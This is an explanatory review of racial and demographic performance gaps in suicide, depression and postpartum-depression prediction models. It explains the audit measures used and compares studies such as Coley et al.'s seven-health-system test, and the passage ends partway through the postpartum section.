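# Racial and Demographic Bias in Mental Health Prediction Models: Subgroup Audits and Monitoring Over Time

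## How do psychiatric risk models work, and what does a subgroup audit check?

A psychiatric risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of a future event, such as a suicide attempt, a first episode of psychosis or a readmission to hospital. Researchers have published dozens of these models since 2015, many for suicide and self-harm, and some health systems now show clinicians the results. A model can predict well on average but poorly for one group of patients, and research teams have reported such gaps between racial groups in suicide prediction. A health system can look for these gaps with a subgroup audit, which is a planned comparison of a model's performance, and sometimes its consequences, across groups of patients.

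### One model, from record to flag

The Mental Health Research Network, a group of research centers inside large American health systems, developed one of the best-documented suicide models. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) built it in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, using 20 million visits by about 3 million people to mental health specialists, or to primary care clinics that recorded a mental health diagnosis. For each visit, they collected up to five years of history: diagnoses, dispensed psychiatric drugs, past suicide attempts and injuries, stays in hospitals and emergency departments, and answers to the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose ninth item concerns thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. They also included age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance and neighborhood income.

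Most of these inputs are yes-or-no items, such as "depression diagnosis in the past year." The model, a logistic regression, gives each item a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item from the record, usually 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is its weight. A procedure called LASSO shrinks the weak weights to zero, which drops those items. In the model for attempts within 90 days of a specialty visit, 94 predictors remained. A depression diagnosis, a drug abuse diagnosis and an answer of "nearly every day" to the ninth question had some of the largest weights. A weight doesn't prove that an item causes attempts, and Simon and colleagues point out that a recent benzodiazepine prescription probably marks a patient already at risk. The score also depends on what clinicians wrote down, so a patient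 with undiagnosed depression gets no points for it.

A risk model's scores affect care only after someone sets a threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged for attention. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes two pilots. In a Kaiser Permanente Washington clinic, the clinician's schedule flagged any patient whose score exceeded the 95th percentile. At HealthPartners, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, case managers received a weekly list of members in the top 2.5% and telephoned them. Neither health system told patients that a model had flagged them. Both expected a flag to be followed by the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured risk assessment, after which the clinician decided what to do. Simon and colleagues had proposed such an assessment for patients with a predicted risk above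 5% and, for those above 10%, a personal safety plan with counseling about access to lethal means.

Richards, Yarborough and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care*, report that the Washington pilot used a threshold of at least 3% predicted risk. A fixed probability threshold like this flags more visits where patients are sicker, whereas a percentile threshold flags a fixed share of the population used to define it. An auditor has to find out which one the software applies.

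The Washington flag changed less than its designers hoped. Over three and a half months, it newly marked 161 of 4,789 visits. In 57 of those, the old workflow already required an assessment because the patient had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, and clinicians completed 54. In the other 104, only the flag called for an assessment, and clinicians completed 11. The form of the alert seems to matter a good deal. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) randomized encounters with high-scoring patients in Vanderbilt neurology clinics to a pop-up window or a passive icon. Clinicians chose to screen in 42% of the pop-up encounters and 4% of the icon encounters. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in more than 50 clinics designed to test whether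 flags prevent suicide attempts.

### The basic measures

The base rate is how common the event is in a given group. In the specialty clinics, an attempt followed 0.62% of visits within 90 days. Base rates differ between groups. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) reported recorded attempts after 0.80% of specialty visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 0.71% of those by White patients and 0.52% of those by Black patients.

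Sensitivity is the share of people who have the event whom the model flagged beforehand. Specificity is the share of people who do not have the event whom the model left unflagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, Simon and colleagues report a sensitivity of 43.7%, a specificity of 95.2% and a PPV of 5.4%. (They count visits rather than people, so one patient can appear many times.)

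All three depend on the threshold, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a random person with the event scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This model reached 0.851, and more complex methods add little. When Shortreed and colleagues combined three kinds of model and about 1,500 predictors, the AUC on newer data rose from 0.848 to 0.858.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks visits by risk. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates at which the event occurs. Calibration was very good in the original test, where the top 0.5% of specialty visits had a predicted risk of 13.0% and an actual risk of 12.7%. On the newer data, the AUC hardly changed, but the same design predicted a risk of 14.9% for the top 1% of visits, and attempts followed 10.4% of them.

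Each of these figures is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval is wider when events are rare. The interval around the AUC ran from 0.848 to 0.853 for attempts after specialty visits, compared with 0.848 to 0.875 for suicide deaths, which were far fewer.

### Why most flags are false alarms

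Of 100,000 specialty visits, 620 precede an attempt at the base rate above, and the model flags 43.7% of those, or 271. It also wrongly flags 4.8% of the remaining 99,380, or about 4,770, so each correct flag comes with 17 or 18 false ones. False flags outnumber correct ones despite the low error rate because so few visits precede an attempt. In primary care, sensitivity and specificity were about the same, but the base rate was 0.26%, and PPV fell to 2.5%. For suicide death after a specialty visit, PPV was 0.26%, or one correct flag in nearly 400.

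Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found the same pattern. In the cohort studies, sensitivity was about 45%, so the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. They conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment. Simon and colleagues in effect counter that a 5.4% PPV over 90 days compares well with accepted tools for predicting stroke and heart disease, which often count events over many years.

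Both sides have the arithmetic right. They disagree mostly about what should happen after a patient is flagged. If only 5% of flagged patients go on to have the predicted outcome (a PPV of 5%), a flag can justify asking a patient a few more questions, but it is far too weak to justify hospitalization. Flags are also a poor basis for rationing a helpful treatment, because most of the patients who will need it are not flagged.

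### A gap that the average conceals

Now suppose a health system applies one model, with one threshold, to two groups of patients. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Events | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Base rate | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.28% |
| Flags | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Events caught | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 25% | 57% |
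| Specificity | 89.5% | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| PPV | 1.8% | 0.67% | 1.6% |

The model's sensitivity across the whole population is 57%, but this figure mostly reflects Group A, which has 240 of the 280 events. In Group B, the model misses 30 of 40 events. If it worked as well there as in Group A, it would catch 25 events instead of 10. The difference between two groups on one stated measure is called a performance gap, and here the gap in sensitivity is 37.5 percentage points.

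An audit needs to state which measure it uses. Group B has higher specificity than Group A because the model flags fewer of its visits. Its PPV is lower (10 of 1,500 against 150 of 8,500), but part of that gap comes from Group B's lower base rate, not from how well the model works. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in Group B as in Group A, the lower base rate alone would reduce PPV to about 1.2%, a drop that accounts for roughly half of the gap. Formal fairness criteria conflict on which differences count as unfair.

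The sensitivity gap is probably not due to chance, even though Group B had only 40 events. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 14% to 40% in Group B and 56% to 68% in Group A, so the two intervals are far apart. Both would be wider if the calculation accounted for repeat visits by the same people.

According to figures from Richards and colleagues, the model in the Washington pilot newly flagged 121 of 3,350 visits by White patients and 1 of 286 visits by Black patients. This striking difference is a good reason to look further, but flag counts alone are not enough to calculate the model's sensitivity in either group without the number of suicide attempts in each.

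### What a miss and a false alarm cost

When the model misses someone, that person gets no extra assessment and may go on to attempt suicide or die. In the pilots, clinics kept using the questionnaire, so staff could still notice risk that the model had missed. The danger is greater where staff take the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk, a false reassurance that Spittal and colleagues worry about.

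A false alarm often leads only to a short, unexpected conversation, but the consequences can be more serious. In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients, and 42 reacted well to the idea of such models. Thirteen feared that a flag could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or to legal trouble. Some of them had been hospitalized involuntarily or had police come to their door for a welfare check. Another group of about the same size thought that raising the subject of suicide might itself cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts, but earlier research does not support this fear.

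Some evidence supports the fear of coercion. Emanuel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and co-authors studied involuntary hospitalization in judgment calls, cases in which some physicians would hospitalize and others would not. According to their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*, being hospitalized raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Physicians had evaluated these people for commitment, a much more serious step than a model flagging a patient in a schedule, and the result does not apply to clear-cut cases. Still, a false alarm that leads to a forced admission could cause the harm the model is meant to prevent. Yarborough and colleagues suggest that future studies track psychiatric hospitalizations after a health system introduces a model. They also note that their interviews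 under-represented Black patients, so little is known about how these harms differ between groups.

This is why an audit may have to go beyond error rates. In an example from outside psychiatry, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in young children in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The version without race had more equal sensitivity between Black and other children. But when they modeled the decisions that follow, valuing outcomes largely by dollar cost, they found no significant change in expected benefit, either overall or in the gap between the groups.

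### What recorded race measures

Every comparison by race depends on a field in the patient's record. Usually the patient chooses from a short list at registration or a staff member fills in the field, but it is often left empty. Race was missing for 16% of the visits in the data of Simon and colleagues, and race or ethnicity was unknown for 41% of the patients in the Vanderbilt trial. If patients with missing data differ from the rest, an audit that excludes them will be misleading. Some people reject the listed options and write in their own answers. Richards and colleagues grouped answers such as "Irish," "Ashkenazi Jewish" and "human race" under "Other."

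Analysts then decide how to classify people of more than one race. Simon and colleagues put them in the same category as "other." Shortreed and colleagues, working with similar data from seven health systems, counted each person in every group that person had named. The same patient can therefore belong to different groups in two studies.

The race field in a health record holds a social classification. It is worth auditing by because it can reveal whether a model works poorly for people whom the health system and society have classified in a certain way. Walsh and colleagues call race a social construct but still report it because suicide rates have long differed by race. Race is a poor measure of biology, and Anderson and colleagues warn that using it as a stand-in for genetic difference can build prejudice into a model. The field also doesn't record income, language, migration or experience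 of discrimination, any of which may explain a gap between groups. A category as broad as "Asian" can also hide a model's poor performance in one community within it.

### The stages of an audit

The audit team first fixes the groups, measures and thresholds before anyone sees a result (a pre-specified analysis), so that no one can pick a flattering comparison afterwards. The team then measures performance in each group, with confidence intervals, and tries to explain any gap, which might come from missing records, outcomes that are captured less fully in one group, or the threshold itself. Depending on the explanation, the team may change the threshold, improve the data, rebuild the model or decide to stop using it. People who did not build the model, including patients, should review the findings and the proposed repair. The health system then has to keep monitoring the model, because patients,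 record-keeping and care all change, and a gap that was small at launch can widen.

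## Do suicide prediction models work equally well across racial groups?

Suicide prediction models do not reliably work equally well across racial groups. In the best-known test, two models predicted suicide deaths much less well for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race than for White, Hispanic and Asian patients. Several later tests found small gaps or none, but most of them concerned suicide attempts, which are far more common than deaths, and some had too few events in the smaller groups to have much chance of detecting a gap.

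### The test across seven health systems

R. Yates Coley, an investigator at Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, led the study, which appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in 2021. The institute believed it was the first to check how the latest statistical methods for assessing suicide risk perform in different racial and ethnic groups (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, 2021). Coley and colleagues collected data on every outpatient mental health visit by patients aged 13 or older at seven large health systems between January 2009 and September 2017, almost 14 million visits by 1.4 million people. Suicide followed within 90 days of 3,143 visits, but only 768 people made those visits, because one person can make several in that period.

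The team built two models on the visits of a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The first was a logistic regression with LASSO, the same kind of model that the Mental Health Research Network used to predict suicide attempts. The second was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions, such as a past attempt mattering more in one racial group than in another. Both used the same kinds of records as the network's attempt model, including race and ethnicity. The team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across groups, Coley explained in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), but it was not.

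| Group | Suicides per 10,000 visits | Visits before a suicide (both halves) | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 1.18 | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 2.99 | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 0.56 | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian/Alaska Native | 2.18 | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race not recorded | 5.71 | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

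For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the logistic model ranked visits only a little better than a coin toss would. For Black patients, the AUC looks respectable, but the sensitivity does not. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of risk, the models caught these shares of the visits that preceded a suicide (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| Group | Logistic regression | Random forest |
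|---|---|---|
| White | 62.2% (59.2–65.0) | 52.8% (50.0–55.8) |
| Race not recorded | 27.5% (21.0–34.7) | 29.3% (22.8–36.5) |
| Black | 10.0% (0–23.0) | 6.7% (0–16.7) |

### How a fair AUC can sit beside very low sensitivity

An AUC of 0.775 for Black patients means that, when two visits by Black patients are compared, one followed by a suicide and one that was not, the model scored the first higher about three times in four. Sensitivity depends on whether the visits before a suicide score above a threshold. A threshold at the 90th percentile of all visits flags a tenth of visits overall, but it may flag a larger or smaller share of any one group's visits. If a model gives Black patients generally lower scores, it can rank their visits well relative to one another and still leave nearly all of them below the threshold.

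A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the scores in a group form two bell curves of equal width, one for visits that precede a suicide and one for all the others. Then

sensitivity = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − z)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average score of visits that do not precede a suicide. With an AUC of 0.775, the two curves sit about 1.07 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags the top 10% of Black patients' visits (z = 1.28) would catch about 42% of those that precede a suicide. For sensitivity to fall to 10%, the threshold would have to flag only about 1% of their visits.

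Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, but a well-calibrated model would still give Black patients lower scores on average, because the recorded suicide rate after their visits was about a fifth of the White rate and the models could use race as a predictor. The low sensitivity could therefore arise without any error in the model's calculations, but Black patients who died would still have gone unflagged.

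For patients with no recorded race, the problem was instead that the model ranked their risk poorly. Their suicide rate was the highest of any group, so uniformly low scores would have been an error. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.640 gives a sensitivity of about 22% when the threshold flags a tenth of the group, which is not far from the 27.5% that Coley and colleagues found. Lowering the threshold might recover many of the missed cases among Black patients, but it would mostly add false alarms among patients with no recorded race.

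### How much weight the numbers can bear

The figures for Black patients are based on very few deaths. A random half of 65 visits is about 30, and sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% correspond to detecting 3 and 2 visits out of 30. At the study's average of four visits per death, those 30 visits came from perhaps eight people.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the model's true sensitivity for Black patients were 62%, as it was for White patients, and each of the eight people counted as a single case, the model would identify one or none of them about 6 times in 1,000. Some gap probably existed in these data, but its size is very uncertain. The upper limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity in Black patients is 23%, more than twice the published estimate but still far below the figure for White patients.

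The American Indian and Alaska Native result is weaker because only 21 of the group's visits in the entire dataset preceded a suicide. The test half probably held about ten of these, from two or three people. The published interval for the logistic model's AUC runs from 0.513 to 0.686, which looks narrow for so few people. A fuller record for just one of them could have changed the AUC substantially.

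The group with no recorded race had 313 such visits, and its gap is the best supported in the study. It made up about 4% of the visits and 10% of those that preceded a suicide. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's Council on Minority Mental Health and Health Disparities, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust the health system or have so little access to care that no one records their race. The data aren't enough to tell, and Simon, a co-author, said the team could not identify the cause of the other gaps either.

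Coley concluded that health systems should audit every suicide prediction model by race and ethnicity, and should pause before introducing one that fails the audit. This conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

### Suicide attempts

Auditors have far more suicide attempts to work with than suicide deaths. In the Mental Health Research Network's data, Shortreed and colleagues found that 0.65% of mental health specialty visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days and 0.023% by a suicide death, so attempts were about 28 times as common.

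*Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity* (Papini, Hsin and colleagues, 2023) applied an existing logistic regression to 1.4 million outpatient mental health visits by about 255,000 patients at Kaiser Permanente Northern California in a single year. According to Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023), a suicide attempt followed 9,093 of those visits within 90 days. The AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between racial and ethnic groups.

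Healio's headline is fair as far as the AUC goes. But with specificity at 95%, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (interval 22% to 36%) to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (35% to 60%). American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had the highest attempt rate, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall. At 99% specificity, sensitivity was 7% for patients whose race was "other" or unreported and 38% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. A reader who saw only the AUC would conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone. Papini and colleagues pointed out the differences in sensitivity and urged clinics always to consider other information about risk.

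Other tests of suicide attempt models have found modest gaps that do not all favor the same group. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (2024) tested an adolescent model on one of the better samples, which included 200 Black adolescents who attempted suicide. The AUC was 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for White adolescents. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 0.06 in favor of White adolescents to 0.02 in favor of Black adolescents. For these patients, that rules out anything like the large drop in AUC that Coley and colleagues found for American Indian patients, but it does not rule out a small gap. It also does not show how the model would perform for each group at a given threshold.

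At Vanderbilt University, a suicide risk model had a higher positive predictive value (PPV) for Black patients than for White patients in the group with the highest scores. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* covered 77,973 patients, of whom 78% were White and 16% Black. In the highest-scoring group, clinicians would have had to screen 176 Black patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide, compared with 373 White patients, which gives PPVs of about 0.57% and 0.27%. A higher base rate among Black patients could produce this difference on its own, so it is weak evidence of how well the model ranks them. Only 85 patients in the whole test attempted suicide, so the figure for each racial group is based on few events.

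A preprint from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, suggests that race alone may be too coarse a division. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* evaluates models that predicted attempts over 18 months among about 1.2 million general outpatients, 13,098 patients from psychiatric emergency care and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients. Among outpatients, the AUC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. The researchers found a more consistent pattern when they combined race with gender. The outpatient model worked better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure, and its PPV was higher for Black men than for Black women. An audit by race alone could miss these differences because it would average men and women together.

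### Two imported models in an American Indian health service

The seven-system study leaves open whether a model built elsewhere could be useful in a health service where nearly every patient is American Indian. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two such models at an Indian Health Service facility in the Southwest, with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe. The models were the Mental Health Research Network's logistic regression for primary care and Vanderbilt's random forest.

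The data covered adults seen between 2017 and 2021. Haroz and colleagues excluded contacts at which nobody could have addressed suicide risk, such as vaccine appointments, leaving about 331,600 visits by 13,761 patients, 94% of them American Indian or Alaska Native. In the full dataset, 324 patients had attempted suicide and 37 had died by suicide. For comparison, the researchers defined "existing screening" generously, counting a visit as identified if the patient had a positive screen or a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts in the previous 90 days, or any earlier recorded attempt.

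| | AUC, attempt within 90 days | AUC, suicide death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Network model | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) |
| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.63 (0.46–0.80) |
| Existing screening | 0.66 (0.63–0.70) | 0.48 |

Haroz and colleagues expected both models to lose accuracy in the new setting, but the network model did better than they expected. The visits it scored in the top tenth included 51% of those that preceded a suicide attempt, compared with 20% for the Vanderbilt model. They suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because it relies heavily on counts of billing and administrative codes, which vary with local practice. Both models were badly calibrated at first, but recalibration fixed this.

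Comparing AUCs slightly favors the network model over screening. A yes-or-no screen has only one threshold, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, while a model with a range of scores has more ways to reach a high AUC. At a threshold that matched the screen's sensitivity of 37%, staff using the model would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits to find one that preceded an attempt, compared with 39 for the screen. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two performed about equally well at that sensitivity. The model's advantage was that its threshold could be lowered to reach 70% sensitivity, with 123 evaluations for each correct flag, whereas the screen's sensitivity could not be raised. The screen also identified none of the suicide deaths.

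A model that runs at visits can't help patients who don't come in. Of the 388 suicide attempts with enough earlier data to check, 280 followed a contact at which staff could have intervened, as did 18 of 36 suicide deaths.

In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) then examined how a model and a screen might work together in an Indian Health Service emergency department. The screen was the ASQ, a short set of questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. This time they used a logistic regression model they had built from the facility's own records. They analyzed 26,896 visits by 7,897 American Indian patients. An attempt or death followed 102 of the visits within 90 days. The model's AUC was 0.83, hardly better than that of the imported network model.

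| Who counts as at risk | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ASQ | 17.8% (7.3–28.2) | 2.2% |
| Model score in the top 5% | 42.9% (28.7–57.2) | 3.5% |
| Model score in the top 25% | 78.2% (64.8–91.5) | 1.2% |
| Positive ASQ and score in the top 5% | 12.9% (3.6–22.1) | 5.0% |
| Positive ASQ or score in the top 25% | 79.5% (67.1–92.0) | 1.2% |

Requiring both the ASQ and the model to be positive gives the most reliable flags but misses seven in eight of the visits that should be flagged. Accepting either one catches most of those visits but flags about a quarter of all visits, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the model. Adding the ASQ to the model's wider threshold raised sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points, or roughly one of the 102 visits that should be flagged. The screen may also help by starting a conversation, but staff documented it at only 63% of emergency visits in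 the period. Goklish and colleagues favor using the model alongside the screen as a safety net.

Neither study measures a performance gap between racial groups, because neither has a meaningful comparison group. Of the 353 patients with an attempt or death in the first study, 352 were American Indian or Alaska Native. The results show that a model can rank risk well in an American Indian population, and Haroz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the network's models performed well for Alaska Native patients. They also warn that tribes differ and that one community's result may not hold in another.

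### Newer audits and their limits

A study from UMass Memorial Health, in Massachusetts, shows how an audit can produce an alarming number from very little evidence. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared older machine-learning methods with deep learning on 755,322 visits. The older methods generally had higher AUC, but deep learning had higher sensitivity when the researchers trained and tested the models in the same type of clinic. In primary care, for example, the most sensitive deep-learning model flagged 44% of the visits that preceded an attempt, while the older method with the best AUC flagged 22%.

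Josselyn and colleagues then checked some of the models by race, and in some cases the sensitivity for Black patients was zero. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%. The mental health test data included twelve, so each one changed sensitivity by about eight percentage points. They report these counts, yet they describe the result as unfair treatment of Black patients, in agreement with earlier work. The result is compatible with earlier work, but one patient is too few to confirm it. Their finding that the models worked less well for Hispanic patients deserves more attention, because Hispanic patients made more than three times as many visits as Black patients.

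The outcome that a model's builders choose may matter too. Houtsma, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service*, used data on 800,579 veterans to predict firearm suicides up to ten years after discharge. They compared firearm-specific models with one that ignores the method of suicide. Overall the two approaches practically tied, with AUCs of 0.710 and 0.708. The method-blind model did better at the highest threshold and the firearm model at lower ones. On fairness by sex and by race and ethnicity, the firearm model came out ahead at every threshold. Anyone choosing between the two on AUC would have had almost no reason to prefer the fairer one. (The suicide model that the Department of Veterans Affairs actually runs, REACH VET, has a separate history.)

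In a preprint, *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in models of suicide death in Maryland and found none by race. Their data linked 1,944 suicides, a large number for this field, to hospital and insurance records. But they compared White patients with everyone else, which is a very poor way to find gaps that affect only some groups. In the seven-system study by Coley and colleagues, the logistic model had a higher AUC for Hispanic and Asian patients than for White patients, so pooling all the other groups could have hidden much of the model's worse performance for the rest. Kitchen and colleagues did find large differences between patients with and without an outpatient visit on record, which suggests that sparse records may be a bigger problem than race itself.

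Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, used a national survey of 452,344 adults instead of health records. They fitted one model that lets the weight of each predictor differ by group, and compared it with separate models for each group. The joint model had a higher AUC in all seven racial categories, with gains of 0.33 for Hispanic respondents and 0.23 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander respondents. These gains may be due in large part to the poor performance of the separate models. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the separate model for Hispanic respondents scored 0.67 at most, which is surprisingly low for a group of more than 76,000 people. The survey also asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts over the same year as many of the predictors. The model therefore identifies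 people who have already had these experiences, which is easier than predicting who will have them.

### Why the studies disagree

Predicting suicide death doesn't seem to produce a visible racial gap everywhere. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) predicted death within 90 days in seven health systems, using the same two types of model as Coley's study, but for emergency department visits by patients with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis. The best logistic model had an AUC of 0.823, and performance was similar across racial and ethnic groups. The difference between predicting deaths and predicting attempts therefore may not fully explain the contrast between Coley's results and Papini's.

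The type of clinic might explain the difference. Every patient in the emergency study had just received a relevant diagnosis, which could make their records more alike than those of patients in routine care. The Mass General Brigham results also varied by setting within a single health system. But the emergency study had only 899 visits that preceded a suicide, fewer than a third as many as Coley's. If those visits had the same racial mix as Coley's, about 19 were by Black patients and 6 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Performance may therefore have looked similar across groups only because there were too few of these visits to detect a difference.

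A model's performance also depends on the population, and race is only one way populations differ. The Mental Health Research Network's primary care model had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts in the Indian Health Service. When Josselyn and colleagues applied the network's published primary care weights in Massachusetts, where White patients made 86% of the primary care visits, the AUC was 0.67. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Massachusetts data included only patients with a mental health diagnosis, whereas the Indian Health Service data included all kinds of adult patients, and people at risk are easier to pick out when many of the others have no psychiatric history. Still, a model can evidently perform poorly in a mostly White population and well in a mostly American Indian one. Local coding habits and the choice of patients may affect an AUC as much as race does.

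The number of events explains more of the disagreement than any of these. The most extreme results come from the smallest numbers of events: 21 visits for American Indian patients and 65 for Black patients in Coley's data, and a single Black patient in Massachusetts. The better models ranked patients reasonably well in groups where hundreds had events, such as the 200 Black adolescents or the 352 patients in the Indian Health Service. But the events in those larger samples were almost all attempts, so they can't show that the gap in predicting deaths was due to chance.

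Suicide prediction models performed poorly for people whose race is missing from the record, and small counts do not explain this. Coley and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.640 in that group, even with 313 visits before a suicide. In Papini's data, which used a different outcome, sensitivity at the strictest threshold was lowest in the category that included patients with unreported race, although that category also included people of "other" races.

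No test of suicide death predictions for Black patients has yet been large enough to replace Coley's. At the rate in that study, finding 200 visits that were followed by a suicide would take about 3.6 million mental health visits by Black patients. The seven health systems recorded about 1.2 million such visits in nearly nine years.

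## Do other mental health models show racial or demographic gaps?

Many other mental health models show racial or demographic gaps, but the gaps differ in direction. Some models miss more Black patients than White patients, some miss fewer, and several show no clear racial difference. In the studies of depression and psychosis, the gap between men and women was often larger than any gap between racial groups. Depression is far more common than suicide, so researchers can often compare groups using hundreds or thousands of cases.

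### Depression in four populations

*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) compares the sensitivity across groups of models built on four existing datasets. The table gives the results for logistic regression. A second method, which combines many decision trees, gave similar results.

| Dataset | People | How the researchers identified depression | Sensitivity for women minus men |
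|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN: US children at varying risk of maltreatment | 911 | Own report at age 18 | 41 points |
| Students at a French university | 4,184 | Short screen, then a medical assessment | Not significant |
| NHANES: a US national health survey | 36,259 | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 17 points |
| UK Biobank: British volunteers | 461,033 | Hospital or self-reported diagnosis after joining | 11 points |

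None of the models was very accurate. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is chance) was about 62% in the two small datasets and 72% to 73% in the two large ones. The French and NHANES models estimate whether someone is depressed now, which is closer to screening than to forecasting.

Depression was more common among women than men in the three datasets with a significant sex gap. Among the French students, where the gap was not significant, depression was about equally common in both sexes. This pattern would be expected if the models learn that women are depressed more often and score them higher. A single threshold then catches more of the depressed women but also flags more women who are not depressed. The reverse probably happened to Black patients in the seven-system suicide study.

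The groups a model misses most often are therefore not always the ones society treats worst. In NHANES, sensitivity was 25 points higher for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes. It was also higher for people with heart disease or diabetes than for people without them, and for foreign students in France than for French students. The models were most likely to miss depressed people in groups where depression is less common.

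The sex gap was largest in the smallest dataset, where sex was the most important predictor. Dang and colleagues conclude that more people and more predictors reduce a model's dependence on sex. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in age, country and definition of depression, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Most differences in sensitivity between racial groups were not statistically significant. The exception was LONGSCAN, where the model identified a smaller share of depressed Black participants than of depressed White participants. In the UK Biobank, sensitivity was lowest for people who did not know their ethnicity or preferred not to give it. Suicide models similarly performed poorly for patients with no recorded race.

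### Postpartum depression

Studies of depression after childbirth have reached opposite conclusions about race, partly because they counted different things as depression.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, studied 19,430 patients who gave birth at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Their models predicted whether a patient would score above a cutoff on either of two depression questionnaires, the PHQ-9 or the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, within nine days of delivery. The researchers chose these scores over diagnoses or prescriptions because women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to get either.

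On this outcome, the gap favored minority patients. Among patients who screened positive, the models missed a smaller share of minority patients than of non-Hispanic White patients, by 18.4 percentage points on average. They also flagged minority patients more often, by 23.8 points. Because most patients screened negative, most of the extra flags must have been false alarms. Minority patients had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of screening positive, but that difference is too small to explain the extra flags. The AUC was only 0.60 to 0.64. The models, which used race as a predictor, seem to have raised minority patients' scores in general and to have been poor at identifying which of them would screen positive.

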